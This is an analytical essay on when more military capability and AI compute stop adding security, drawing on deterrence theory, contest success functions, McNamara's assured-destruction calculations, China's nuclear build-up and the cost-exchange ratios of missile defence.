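# When more AI compute and military capability stop adding security

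## What a marginal security return is

The marginal security return of an investment is how much one more unit of it changes a state's security, taking rivals' responses into account. The unit may be a warhead, an interceptor missile or a block of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). The effect of one more unit can differ widely from the effect of the whole investment. For example, a country may depend on its navy for survival and still gain nothing from one more ship. Sufficiency is the level of capability beyond which more adds little or no security.

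A defence planner dividing a budget has to ask every year how much security the next unit would add. That question has an answer only if security comes in degrees. *The concept of security* (Baldwin, 1997) defines security as a low probability of damage to acquired values, which for a state usually include its independence and territory. Because that probability can vary, a state can be more or less secure. Some soldiers have rejected this view, including the American general Jacob Devers, whom Baldwin cites as holding that a half-secure nation is not secure at all. On Devers's view, no defence budget is ever large enough, because no state can reduce the probability of damage to zero. Baldwin replied that people accept some risk to get other things they need. Cave dwellers may have chosen caves for safety, but they still went outside to find food.

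### The net return

Let S stand for a state's security, x for its own capability and y for its rival's. The net return on one more unit of x is then

net return = S_x + S_y · (dy/dx) − c

S_x is the direct effect on the state's security of adding one unit when the rival does nothing. S_y is the effect on the state's security of one more unit in the rival's hands, and it is normally negative. The term dy/dx is the number of units the rival adds in response to each unit the state adds. Multiplying S_y by dy/dx gives the change in the state's security caused by the rival's response. Adding this product to S_x gives dS/dx, the marginal security return. The last term, c, is the cost of the unit, measured by what the same money would have achieved in its best other use.

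Suppose each new squadron of aircraft adds 4 points to a country's security on some scale, and each new rival squadron takes away 3. If the rival builds one squadron for every two the country builds, the return per squadron is 4 − 1.5, or 2.5 points. If the rival builds four for every three, the return is zero.

The return can reach zero or fall below it in three ways. The first is saturation, in which S_x itself shrinks because few useful targets, flaws or tasks are left. A second warhead aimed at a city that the first will destroy adds almost nothing, whatever the rival does. The second is an offset, in which S_x stays large but the rival's own investment cancels it. A British army memorandum of 1903 described such a case, in which Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It concluded that if both built, Britain would have spent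 a good deal of money and be no better off, but it recommended building anyway because a Russian railway with no British one would be much worse. Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the memorandum never considered the case in which neither side built.

The third way is provocation, where the return turns negative because the new capability makes attack or accident more likely, even if the rival adds nothing to its own forces. For example, missiles accurate enough to destroy a rival's missiles on the ground give that rival a reason to fire early in a crisis.

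A planner may also stop while the return is still positive, because the money would do more good elsewhere. Under Baldwin's rule, rational policy-makers spend on security only as long as its marginal return exceeds the return on other uses. One way to distinguish this case from provocation and offsetting is to ask whether the state should accept the next unit for free. It should accept if it stopped only because it had better uses for its money, and refuse if the unit would provoke a rival. If the problem is that a rival may offset the unit, accepting is worthwhile only if the rival does not respond.

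The hardest term to estimate is dy/dx, because it depends on decisions that another government has not yet made. It also depends on the period the planner considers. If a rival needs five years to respond, the investment adds security for those five years.

### The security dilemma

Rivals respond even when nobody wants a conflict. Jervis described the security dilemma as one in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that large inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade.

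The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on how much defence costs relative to attack. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar that the other side spends on forces for attack. Later writers on missile defence call the amount one side must spend to offset one dollar of the other's spending the cost-exchange ratio. If defence costs less, each reaction is smaller than the step that prompted it. For example, a state adds 100 units, its rival responds with 50, the state adds 25, and the additions shrink towards zero after the two have added about 200 between them. If each reaction is larger than the last, the race keeps growing unless something else stops it. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) similarly defines the overall balance between attack and defence as the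 cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory relative to the cost of the forces defending it.

Jervis separated the cost of offsetting a weapon from whether a state, with the forces already in place, does better to strike first or absorb an attack. The greater the advantage of striking first, the more provocative the weapon is, so even a weapon that is cheap to counter can endanger its owner.

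*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a shift towards attack can leave states better off. In its model, two states choose their level of arms and then decide whether to attack. States do best when defence has a strong advantage, because modest forces keep the peace. They do worst when neither side of the balance has a strong advantage, because deterring attack takes heavy armament and the wars that still happen are long and destructive. A strong advantage for attack makes war likely but shorter and less destructive.

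### Warheads and computing power as investments

In the formula, x can be the quantity of any capability. For AI, x is largely compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Training compute builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over very large amounts of data. Inference compute runs the finished model, and each further answer or hour of work uses more of it.

Compute is dual-use, meaning the same rented chips can run a bank's customer service and an intelligence agency's translation. This changes the cost term. A warhead earns nothing, so a treasury always has a reason to ask whether the next one is worth buying. But a data centre may pay for itself, and its owner may keep expanding for reasons unrelated to security long after dS/dx has reached zero. Dual use probably also raises dy/dx. Jervis argued that a state can arm without frightening its neighbours when they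 can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and that distinction is hard to make for a building full of general-purpose chips.

A warhead is also a stock, which its owner can keep until it is needed, with some upkeep. Computing capacity is a flow that the owner must continually renew, because unused chip time can't be saved and chips become outdated as newer ones appear. A trained model is somewhere in between, since the file costs little to keep but loses value as rivals field better models. A state that stops buying warheads stays roughly where it was for a good while at least, whereas one that stops buying chips falls behind any state that continues, so "enough" compute has to mean a rate of spending.

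### Two formulas for the chance of winning

To put numbers on S_x and S_y, analysts often use a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of success from what both have invested. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set two families of such formulas side by side. The ratio form comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who devised it for lobbying. In its simplest version a side's chance is

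p = x / (x + y)

The difference form, which Hirshleifer proposed as the neglected alternative, is a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[k(y − x)])

Here k sets how steeply the odds respond to a lead. The table holds the rival at 100 and uses k = 0.02, one of the values Hirshleifer plotted. The gains are increases in the chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Own investment | Ratio form: chance | Gain from next unit | Difference form: chance | Gain from next unit |
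|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.998 | 0.005 |

In the ratio form, marginal returns diminish from the first unit. In the difference form, they rise until the two sides are level, then fall quickly as the lead grows. Hirshleifer thought the difference form described war better, because a side gains enormously by going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more. A variant of the ratio form raises x and y to a power m. When m is above 1, marginal returns also rise at first, but they always peak before the two sides are level. For m = 3 and a rival at 100, the peak is at about 79.

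Whether a leader should keep investing depends on which formula is used. Suppose a state is at 400, its rival is fixed at 100, and victory is worth 10,000 units of investment to the state. In the ratio form, the next unit raises the expected prize by 4 units, so the state should keep investing until it reaches 900. In the difference form, the next unit raises the expected prize by only about half a unit, so the state should have stopped at 364.

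All of this assumes that the rival adds nothing. If the rival matches every unit, the ratio form gives 0.50 at 100, 200 and 400, so neither side gains. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) noted in *Technologies of Conflict* that the ratio form leaves the odds unchanged when both sides grow in the same proportion, while the difference form leaves them unchanged when both add the same amount. In the ratio form, a state at 400 facing a rival at 100 therefore loses the whole benefit of a new unit if the rival adds a quarter of one. In the difference form, the rival has to add a full unit. The ratio form gives a leader more reason to continue against a passive rival, but it also lets a trailing rival cancel the leader's gain with a smaller addition.

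The ratio and difference forms also give very different results when both sides grow, as they would with a technology whose quantities multiply every few years. If two states with 200 and 100 units each expand tenfold, the leader's chance of winning stays at 0.67 in the ratio form. In the difference form, with k unchanged, it rises to near certainty because the lead grows from 100 units to 1,000.

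The formulas also differ in whether a rival ever gives up. Hirshleifer showed that in the ratio form, peace without any investment can never be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing course alone. If both invest nothing and share the prize, the smallest investment by one of them raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. In the difference form, the same investment raises that chance only slightly, so peace can be an equilibrium if the prize is small enough. One side can also give up while the other invests. Hirshleifer worked through a contest with k = 0.04 in which one player values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first player invests about 66 and the second nothing, giving them chances of 0.93 and 0.07. With the same stakes in the simple ratio form, they invest 64 and 16. The first player invests almost the same amount in both forms, but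 the second drops out only in the difference form. Ewerhart and Sun later studied the difference form with any number of players in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, and found that at most one player invests unless luck plays only a small part in the outcome.

Hirshleifer assigned the ratio form to something like an ideal battlefield, with uniform ground, full information and weapons that stay effective. The difference form suits contests with refuges, poor information and tired victors, in which the loser keeps something. Jia and Skaperdas attribute the difference between the two forms to how luck affects the contest. If luck multiplies a side's strength, the ratio form results. If luck adds or subtracts an amount unrelated to strength, the difference form results, provided the luck follows a suitable distribution. They also report a derivation of the ratio form from contests in which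 more effort means more independent attempts and the best attempt wins, as in research or the search for software flaws. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a review of models of competitive resource allocation, recommends the ratio form for market competition and cybersecurity investment.

Jia and Skaperdas found little work that estimates these functions from data, partly because good records of battles are scarce. Hirshleifer cited curves that the military historian Trevor Dupuy drew from fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. The turning point in these curves is generally close to equal strength, which favours the difference form for land battles. Hwang's *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009) fits several forms to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. It notes that changing the formula can drastically alter a model's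 results and that there is no consensus on which formula is right. Infantry and tank battles are also a weak guide to missiles or software. A planner would do well to run both forms and distrust any advice that holds under only one.

### Winning chances and safety

Even the right formula would give only the chance of winning, which is a proxy for security. Security also depends on whether the contest happens. Suppose a new weapon raises a state's chance of victory from 60% to 70% but doubles the yearly chance of war from 10% to 20%. The yearly risk of defeat then rises from 4% to 6%. Victory may also be worth little. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) studies contests, including warfare, in which the contestants' effort changes the value of the prize.

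AI may harm both sides, whoever is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from that catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. As in Hirshleifer's difference form, states are most tempted to race when they are near parity. But if a state considers losing control bad enough, pausing is its best choice, even though racing would improve its odds of coming first.

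Ordinary military spending can add fighting power without adding much safety. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers 161 countries over 75 years. A 12% rise in a country's military spending, the average yearly change, was associated with no detectable increase in conflict over the next two or three years and a fall of about 2% in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. The same rise in total spending by all the parties to a war was associated with 1.8% more battle deaths a year. The paper suggests that higher spending does not make wars much rarer partly because conflict tends to persist: the best predictor of fighting in a given year is fighting the year before.

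The average combines a 3.6% fall in the long-run likelihood of conflict in democracies with a 0.84% rise in autocracies. Most of the decline was in civil wars. The country-level data showed no clear effect on wars between states, but a separate analysis of pairs of countries, which counted indirect conflict such as support for the other's enemies, did find one. Governments tend to arm when they expect conflict, so the true effect may be more favourable than these figures suggest. Still, the averages combine spending on soldiers' pay with spending on missiles, so the absence of provocation on average is only weak evidence that a particular weapon won't provoke conflict.

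The proxy fits nuclear weapons worst, because their main use is deterrence, which means dissuading an attack by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gains. A state can deter an enemy it has no hope of defeating. Jervis described mutual deterrence as the condition that holds when neither side can protect itself. It depends on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. If the prospect of 100 warheads arriving is enough to stop a rival, a state needs only 100 that can survive and get through, whether the rival owns 200 warheads or 2,000. The rival's numbers matter only if they help it find and destroy more of the force before launch or intercept more of it afterwards. Neither of Hirshleifer's formulas captures this, because in both a larger rival always means worse odds. American planners in the 1960s accordingly defined sufficiency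 as an absolute amount, about 400 megatons of explosive power delivered on the Soviet Union.

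## Assured destruction: how many warheads were enough

The figure of 400 megatons came from the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968. McNamara wanted to cap the American nuclear force and based the cap on assured destruction, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after absorbing a surprise attack. The economist Alain Enthoven ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, which did the supporting calculations. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith, describes them.

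### The damage table

The analysts counted warheads in one-megaton equivalents, because the area a bomb flattens grows more slowly than its explosive yield. A warhead of Y megatons counts as Y^(2/3) equivalents. A 100-kiloton warhead has a tenth of the yield of a one-megaton warhead but counts as about 0.22 equivalents, so five 100-kiloton warheads flatten slightly more area than a single one-megaton warhead.

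The table gives McNamara's mid-1960s estimates for warheads delivered on Soviet cities, assuming that the Soviet Union had few fallout shelters. The last column shows the additional deaths per added warhead at each step.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
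| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 38,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 23,000 |

Assured destruction is a clear case of saturation because the first warheads are aimed at the largest cities and each later one at a smaller place. McNamara noted that beyond about 850 warheads, the United States would be attacking towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

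The curve for industry flattens sharply at 400 warheads. Doubling from 100 to 200 destroys another 15% of Soviet industry and the next doubling another 9%, but the doublings from 400 to 800 and from 800 to 1,600 add only 3% each. Deaths, by contrast, rise by 21 to 26 million with each of the four doublings. The number of deaths added by each extra warhead therefore roughly halves every time the force doubles, both below and above 400, so a planner who looked only at deaths would find no obvious place to stop.

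Choosing 400 therefore also required deciding how much damage was enough, and that standard changed over time. In November 1963 McNamara's standard was the destruction of 150 cities, 30% of the Soviet population, 50% of industry, and the government and its military controls. *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation* (McNamara, 1964), a memorandum to President Johnson, set it at about a quarter of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. McNamara conceded that nobody could specify the amount precisely, but thought this much seemed reasonable. The standard later fell to 20–25% of the population and 50% of industry. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their book, Enthoven and Smith called that standard a judgment which the secretary had reached and the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

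By the table's figures, 200 warheads fall just short of the 1964 standard and 400 exceed it. But by Enthoven and Smith's own estimates, which differ slightly from McNamara's earlier ones, 200 warheads would kill 21% of the population and destroy 72% of industry, enough to meet the lower end of the final standard. So 400 was a comfortable round number in the range where more warheads would destroy little more industry, and an equally careful analyst could have defended 200.

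### What the figure was for

McNamara had first considered a different aim, proposing in a June 1962 speech that the United States mainly target Soviet military forces in a nuclear war and spare cities, at least at the start. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, then asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles and more bombers. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, recalled that McNamara repeatedly asked what the ceiling was. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) reports that Kaufmann called assured destruction a white lie and "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily".

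Cities suited assured destruction as targets because they don't move and countries build few new ones. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) contrasts them with the targets of counterforce, the enemy's own nuclear weapons, whose number and strength depend on what the enemy does. For example, a missile of moderate accuracy and yield may be able to destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch of pressure, but probably can't destroy the same silo after the enemy hardens it to 2,000. Unlike a force sized to destroy cities, a force sized to destroy missiles therefore has no upper limit unless the rival stops building.

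In a budget memorandum for fiscal years 1963 to 1967, McNamara proposed spending $31.3 billion on long-range nuclear forces. The services wanted another $9.7 billion, but McNamara judged the extra forces "an increment not worth the cost", according to the text published by the National Security Archive, a research library of declassified documents. He also rejected "minimum deterrence", the proposal to rely on a small force of missile submarines, in a memorandum included in the Archive's compilation on the American nuclear posture (National Security Archive, 2020).

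In his December 1963 *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, the federal budget director, Kermit Gordon, applied the assured-destruction test to McNamara's own requests and questioned any Minuteman missiles beyond the 950 already approved. In the summer of 1963, the Pentagon had argued for 1,200, saying that more would add little usable military power and fewer would leave too much risk if things went badly. An official who circulated a critique of that argument, the *Comment on DOD Memorandum* published by the Office of the Historian, suspected that Enthoven would respond by changing the rationale for the figures but not the figures themselves.

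The final number was 1,000. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that McNamara had picked "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. Critics thought fewer would do, but the alternatives with political weight came from the Air Force and ranged from 2,400 to 10,000. Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) reproduces the passage from Bundy's history of the bomb, *Danger and Survival*.

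These accounts suggest that the damage curve gave McNamara a respectable reason to refuse the next request, but didn't determine the size of the American force. That is a more modest use of marginal returns, but still a valuable one. Measured against the low end of the Air Force's range, his refusal avoided 1,400 missiles.

The force was far larger than 400 warheads. In his 1967 *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 bombers. More than 2,200 weapons were on alert, averaging over a megaton each, so fewer than one in five had to reach their targets to deliver 400 megatons. Part of the surplus was deliberate, because McNamara's staff wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles each to be able to deliver 400 megatons alone. Another part came from a wrong guess about dy/dx, the rival's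 response. McNamara later wrote that the United States had built its force to counter a massive Soviet expansion that it could not rule out, and would have built less with better information about Soviet plans.

### Why 400 delivered can require 1,300

The table counts warheads that arrive. A state that wants to deter a surprise attack has to own enough for 400 to be left after the attack. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built this into a mathematical model of missile war, which they set out in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984). Their model follows the exchange of missiles over time, but its condition for deterrence reduces to

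x ≥ D + r · y

Here x is the number of warheads a state owns and y is the number its rival owns. D is the number the state must be able to deliver to deter its rival, and r is the number of the state's warheads that each rival warhead would destroy in a first strike.

Suppose D is 400 and the rival has 1,000 warheads, each of which would destroy half of one of the state's warheads on average (r = 0.5). The state needs 400 + 500, or 900 warheads. If the rival's accuracy improves and r rises to 0.9, the state needs 1,300. The requirement has grown by 400, the same as D, even though the rival has added no warheads and its cities are no harder to destroy. A state that lowers r from 0.9 to 0.5 by hardening its silos or moving missiles to submarines gains as much as it would from 400 new warheads.

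In this model, another warhead helps close the gap until the arsenal reaches the threshold. After that, the marginal security return falls to zero, apart from a margin against error. That margin may be worth having, because r is very hard to estimate. Leitenberg surveyed more than 40 published models of American and Soviet missile exchanges and found enormous variation in their results. Nobody had ever fired hundreds of missiles at once, so analysts had to guess how many would work, how accurate they would be, and whether the first explosions would destroy the warheads arriving behind them. They also had to guess whether the victim would launch its own missiles before the attack landed.

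When both sides need a force that can survive, each side's purchases raise the other's requirement. If the two sides are identical, each needs D/(1 − r) warheads, which is 800 at r = 0.5 and 4,000 at r = 0.9. At r = 1 or above, no number is enough, because every warhead one side adds destroys at least one of the other's. Missiles that carry several warheads made this a practical worry from around 1970. One incoming warhead that destroys a silo may destroy three warheads on the missile inside, so r can exceed 1 for that part of the force. Submarines at sea kept the average r much lower.

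Intriligator and Brito concluded that two states with small forces may each be able to disarm the other, that building up can leave neither able to do so, and that cutting back can undo this. Many supporters of disarmament found this conclusion unwelcome. With r at 0.5 and 1,000 warheads each, an attacker that fires everything leaves its victim with 500, which is more than the 400 needed. If both sides cut to 600, the victim is left with only 300. Even if both sides honestly observed the equal cut, each would have had a reason to strike first in a crisis and a reason to fear that the other would.

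The result depends heavily on D. If 100 delivered warheads are enough to deter, the threshold at r = 0.5 is 200 per side and the cut to 600 is harmless. The result also assumes that the cut leaves r unchanged, but an agreement that first removes accurate missiles with multiple warheads can lower both r and the totals. The condition describes when an attacker would avoid unacceptable punishment, but doesn't predict that a government would attack. The model does show that a lower number isn't automatically safer, and that negotiators should consider which weapons are removed as well as how many.

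### RAND's case against minimum deterrence

Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen of RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, had made the point about survival before McNamara took office. They were arguing against minimum deterrence, whose supporters thought the prospect of about ten million Soviet dead would be enough to deter an attack. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) replied that ten million was about a twentieth of the Soviet population, and that the country had lost more than twice as many people in the Second World War and recovered.

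Wohlstetter and Rowen's deeper objection was that an attacker compares risks. A Soviet leader who believed in a crisis that the United States was about to strike first and kill 150 million people might see ten million deaths from retaliation as the lesser disaster. They concluded that the threat had to be many times larger, though they admitted that no exact line existed between ten million deaths, which they thought definitely too few, and 150 million, which was more than enough. McNamara's standard largely met this objection, since he expected 400 delivered warheads to kill 68 million people, nearly seven times the minimum-deterrence figure of ten million.

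Wohlstetter and Rowen also objected to calculations of "overkill" that counted the warheads a country owned before an attack. Retaliation needs someone alive with the authority to order it, information about what has happened, and a way to get the order to the crews. Extra warheads do little to provide any of these. If the attack has cut off every commander, a force of 4,000 warheads may deliver no more than a force of 400. They therefore wanted a larger share of spending to go to protected control centres and communications, although they also wanted more missiles in hardened shelters. In the model's terms, further spending may still add a good deal of security after extra warheads have stopped doing so.

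Their last argument was that deterrence might fail through accident or miscalculation, and a state that had prepared only to destroy cities would then be unable to protect its own people. In one scenario for 1963, they estimated that better-protected forces, a modest ability to attack Soviet bases and sheltered air defences could reduce American deaths from 160 million to 60 million. Fallout shelters could reduce that further, to about 30 million.

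This is the most serious challenge to a fixed ceiling, because spending well after the 400th warhead could still save 100 million lives. Wohlstetter and Rowen acknowledged that the better a state can limit damage to itself, the more its rival has to fear a first strike, and the stronger the rival's reason to go first. They thought this provocation was tolerable because a competent enemy could still kill 40 or 50 million Americans, which no president would risk lightly. McNamara came to doubt that damage limitation would save so many lives, because the Soviet Union could offset it by adding weapons. This problem became most acute with missile defence.

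### Wohlstetter's attack on the criterion

In a 1974 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), Wohlstetter criticized the assured destruction standard, which critics by then called "mutual assured destruction," or MAD. His first objection was that if the threat failed, carrying it out would mean killing tens of millions of people who had no part in the decision to attack. The physicist Herbert York had proposed limiting American missile warheads to 12.5 kilotons each. Wohlstetter estimated that even with those warheads, a successful launch of three-quarters of the Minuteman III missiles and under half of the Poseidon submarine missiles would promptly kill nearly 100 million Soviet civilians.

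Wohlstetter also doubted that anyone would believe the threat to strike Soviet cities when an ally was the victim. If the Soviet Union attacked military bases in West Germany and left American cities alone, an American strike on Soviet cities would lead the Soviets to destroy American ones. He proposed threatening military forces instead, chosen partly for their distance from towns. He argued that losing a large part of its army along a tense border would be a disaster for any government, and that this threat would be easier to believe because carrying it out would not be suicidal.

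Defenders of the standard answered the moral charge by saying that it measured what the force could do, in order to decide how much to buy, and had never been a plan for fighting a war. The historical record mostly supports them. Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "we never targeted cities", although strikes on military targets would have killed tens of millions of civilians anyway. Wohlstetter knew of this defence but doubted that the accounting itself was relevant. It is unclear why a state should size its force by a task it does not intend to perform.

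The best reply to Wohlstetter is that his alternative, unlike assured destruction, gave no number. He insisted that there was no need to attack every military target, and pointed out that American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had been two and a half times higher in the mid-1950s, although the United States had aimed at military targets throughout. That is good evidence against the claim that such targeting must produce an endless arms race. But someone still has to decide which targets are enough, and the request for 10,000 Minuteman missiles shows that the Air Force was inclined to set the figure very high in 1962. Wohlstetter was probably right about the options a president should have in a war, but McNamara was probably right that a defence secretary needs a number when setting a budget.

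### Whether superiority buys bargaining power

Even if 400 delivered warheads deter an attack, a larger force might help a state get its way in a crisis. Bundy argued both for and against this view within five years. In 1964 he wrote that missiles were subject to diminishing returns like any other commodity, but that presidents had still sought superiority over the Soviet Union, and that the value of superiority for peace had never been small. By 1969 he thought the arms race had reached a political stalemate that no foreseeable advantage would break, because ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) sets the two statements side by side.

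Paul Nitze, a long-serving American defence official, made the best-known argument for nuclear superiority in the 1970s. If the Soviet Union used a small part of its force to destroy most American land-based missiles, he argued, the president could still order an attack on Soviet cities, but would know that the remaining Soviet weapons would then destroy American cities. He might therefore not retaliate, and if both governments could foresee this, the Soviet Union could extract concessions without firing anything. Critics including Bundy and the physicist Richard Garwin replied that such a strike probably wouldn't work, and that no Soviet leader could count on an American president doing nothing after it. The dispute is more about what each leader expects the other to do under extreme pressure than about numbers of warheads.

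Boylan and colleagues added that Soviet leaders did not seem to share the American idea of sufficiency. They cited an account of the Soviet minister Anastas Mikoyan telling allied ambassadors that Moscow had put missiles in Cuba partly to change the balance of power. If a rival believes that the number of weapons matters, that number may affect its behaviour even if it is wrong.

Two statistical papers from 2013 came to opposite conclusions about whether a larger nuclear arsenal helps a state achieve its goals. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, which gave 52 observations because he counted each pair of opponents once from each side. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its basic goals about half the time, and the state with the smaller one about one time in seven. Kroenig argues that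 a crisis is a contest in taking risks. Both sides would suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but in his account the side that would suffer somewhat less is willing to take greater risks.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, looked at just over 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up. Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for states without nuclear weapons. They argued that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking things, because using one over a limited dispute would damage the attacker's own interests so much that the target doesn't believe the threat.

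The papers conflict partly because they measure different things. Kroenig can count a state as a winner if it keeps what it already had, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count a success only if the target gives way. Nuclear strength could help a state stand firm and still be nearly useless for coercion. Kroenig's 20 crises also involve the same few countries repeatedly, above all the United States and the Soviet Union. When the United States had more warheads, it usually also had a larger economy and a stronger navy, and 20 crises are too few to separate these influences with much confidence.

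Even if Kroenig is right, only one side can have an advantage in numbers, and the other can remove it by building more. Henry Kissinger recalled that in 1962 the Soviet Union had 60 or 70 truly strategic weapons to about 2,000 American ones. Leitenberg found that the American advantage had essentially disappeared by the mid-1970s, because the Soviet Union had built more missiles, put several warheads on each and hardened its silos. The United States had perhaps 15 years of whatever bargaining power superiority brings, and by the end of them it faced thousands more Soviet warheads. A state can eventually have enough warheads to survive an attack, but if it wants to stay ahead, it has to keep buying them until its rival gives up.

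### China's build-up

China followed something close to minimum deterrence for decades. In 2020, the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, then allowed the United States and Russia about 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. China's stockpile has grown quickly since 2020. In its December 2025 annual report, the Pentagon put it in the low 600s in 2024 and expected it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has also built roughly 320 missile silos in three fields, and the Pentagon thought China had loaded more than 100 of them.

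Intriligator and Brito's condition offers one explanation that doesn't assume China wants superiority. About 124 warheads of 475 kilotons could have threatened a quarter of the American population of 1999, assuming that each started fires lethal out to nine kilometres. If China's D is 124 and the American force is 1,550 warheads, China with 200 warheads meets the condition only if each American warhead would destroy fewer than 0.05 Chinese ones. The limit rises to about 0.3 with 600 Chinese warheads and nearly 0.6 with 1,000. These figures are rough because many Chinese warheads are smaller or can't reach the United States, and American missile defences might stop some of the rest. But they show that a state worried about more accurate American missiles, or about AI-aided tracking of its mobile launchers, could want several times as many warheads for purely defensive reasons.

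China would probably have made much the same purchases so far if it wanted bargaining power. Beijing might want to deter American nuclear threats during a war over Taiwan, or it might believe, as Mikoyan apparently did, that the balance of forces shapes politics. How much further the arsenal grows would tell us more about China's motive. Stopping near 1,000 warheads while making them harder to find would fit a desire for a force that could survive an attack. Growth well past the American total would be hard to explain that way.

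The United States can meet the assured-destruction test fairly easily. China had more than eight times as many people as Russia in 1999, so threatening a quarter of its population would have taken 368 of the same warheads, compared with 51 for Russia. To have enough left for both after a combined attack by 1,000 Chinese and 1,550 Russian warheads, the United States needs 419 + 2,550r warheads, where r is the number of American warheads each attacking warhead destroys. A force of 1,550 is enough as long as r is below about 0.44. American submarines carry most of the deployed warheads, and an enemy that can't find the submarines at sea can't destroy them, however many warheads it adds. By this measure, China's expansion raises the value of keeping submarines hidden far more than the value of another American warhead.

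The congressional commission on America's strategic posture reached a different conclusion in 2023, recommending that the United States prepare a larger or differently composed force to deter Russia and China at the same time. The commission rejected targeting cities as the basis of deterrence and wanted American weapons to threaten what the two governments value, including their military forces. By that standard, each new silo adds a target, and at two warheads per silo, China's 320 silos alone would require 640 American warheads. That total includes warheads for any silos China leaves empty, because American planners may not know which those are.

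## Missile defence: when a rival can cancel each dollar

Extra warheads lost value in the 1960s because planners ran out of large cities to aim them at. Missile defence still had cities to protect, but the Soviet Union could change its force to offset it. The defences the US Army proposed would have saved tens of millions of lives if the Soviet force had stayed the same. Their lasting value depended on the relative cost of defence and response. If Moscow could restore its threat for less than the defences cost, each American dollar would buy protection only until Moscow responded.

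### Kent's damage-limiting study

Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, estimated that cost for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. The first version of Kent's study, *Damage Limiting* (Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1964), compares four ways of reducing the harm from a Soviet attack: shelters, missile defences around cities, bomber defences around the same cities, and American missiles that would destroy Soviet ones before launch. It measures success by the share of American people and industry that would survive.

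The study assumed that Soviet planners knew where the defences were and aimed each missile where it would destroy the most. They could therefore skip a defended city until a missile aimed at any remaining undefended one would destroy little. Kent recalled in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008) that his team plotted survivors against spending for each kind of protection and measured the slopes with a ruler. They then shifted money between the kinds of protection until another dollar saved the same number of people in each.

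The first $5.8 billion, spent on fallout shelters, raised the share of Americans surviving a 400-missile attack from 30% to 52%. Another $9.3 billion for missile and bomber defences raised it only to 58%.

The study then estimated how much the United States would have to spend to keep the same share of its industry intact each time the Soviet Union added a missile, which cost about $25 million. The ratios below are American dollars per Soviet dollar. In the last two columns, the United States can also attack Soviet missiles in their silos. The study gave no ratios for 80%.

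| Industry surviving | Cost of offsetting one more missile with city defences | Ratio, city defences only | Ratio, also attacking silos (three missiles per site) | Ratio, also attacking silos (one missile per site) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 million | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 60% | $140 million | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2 |
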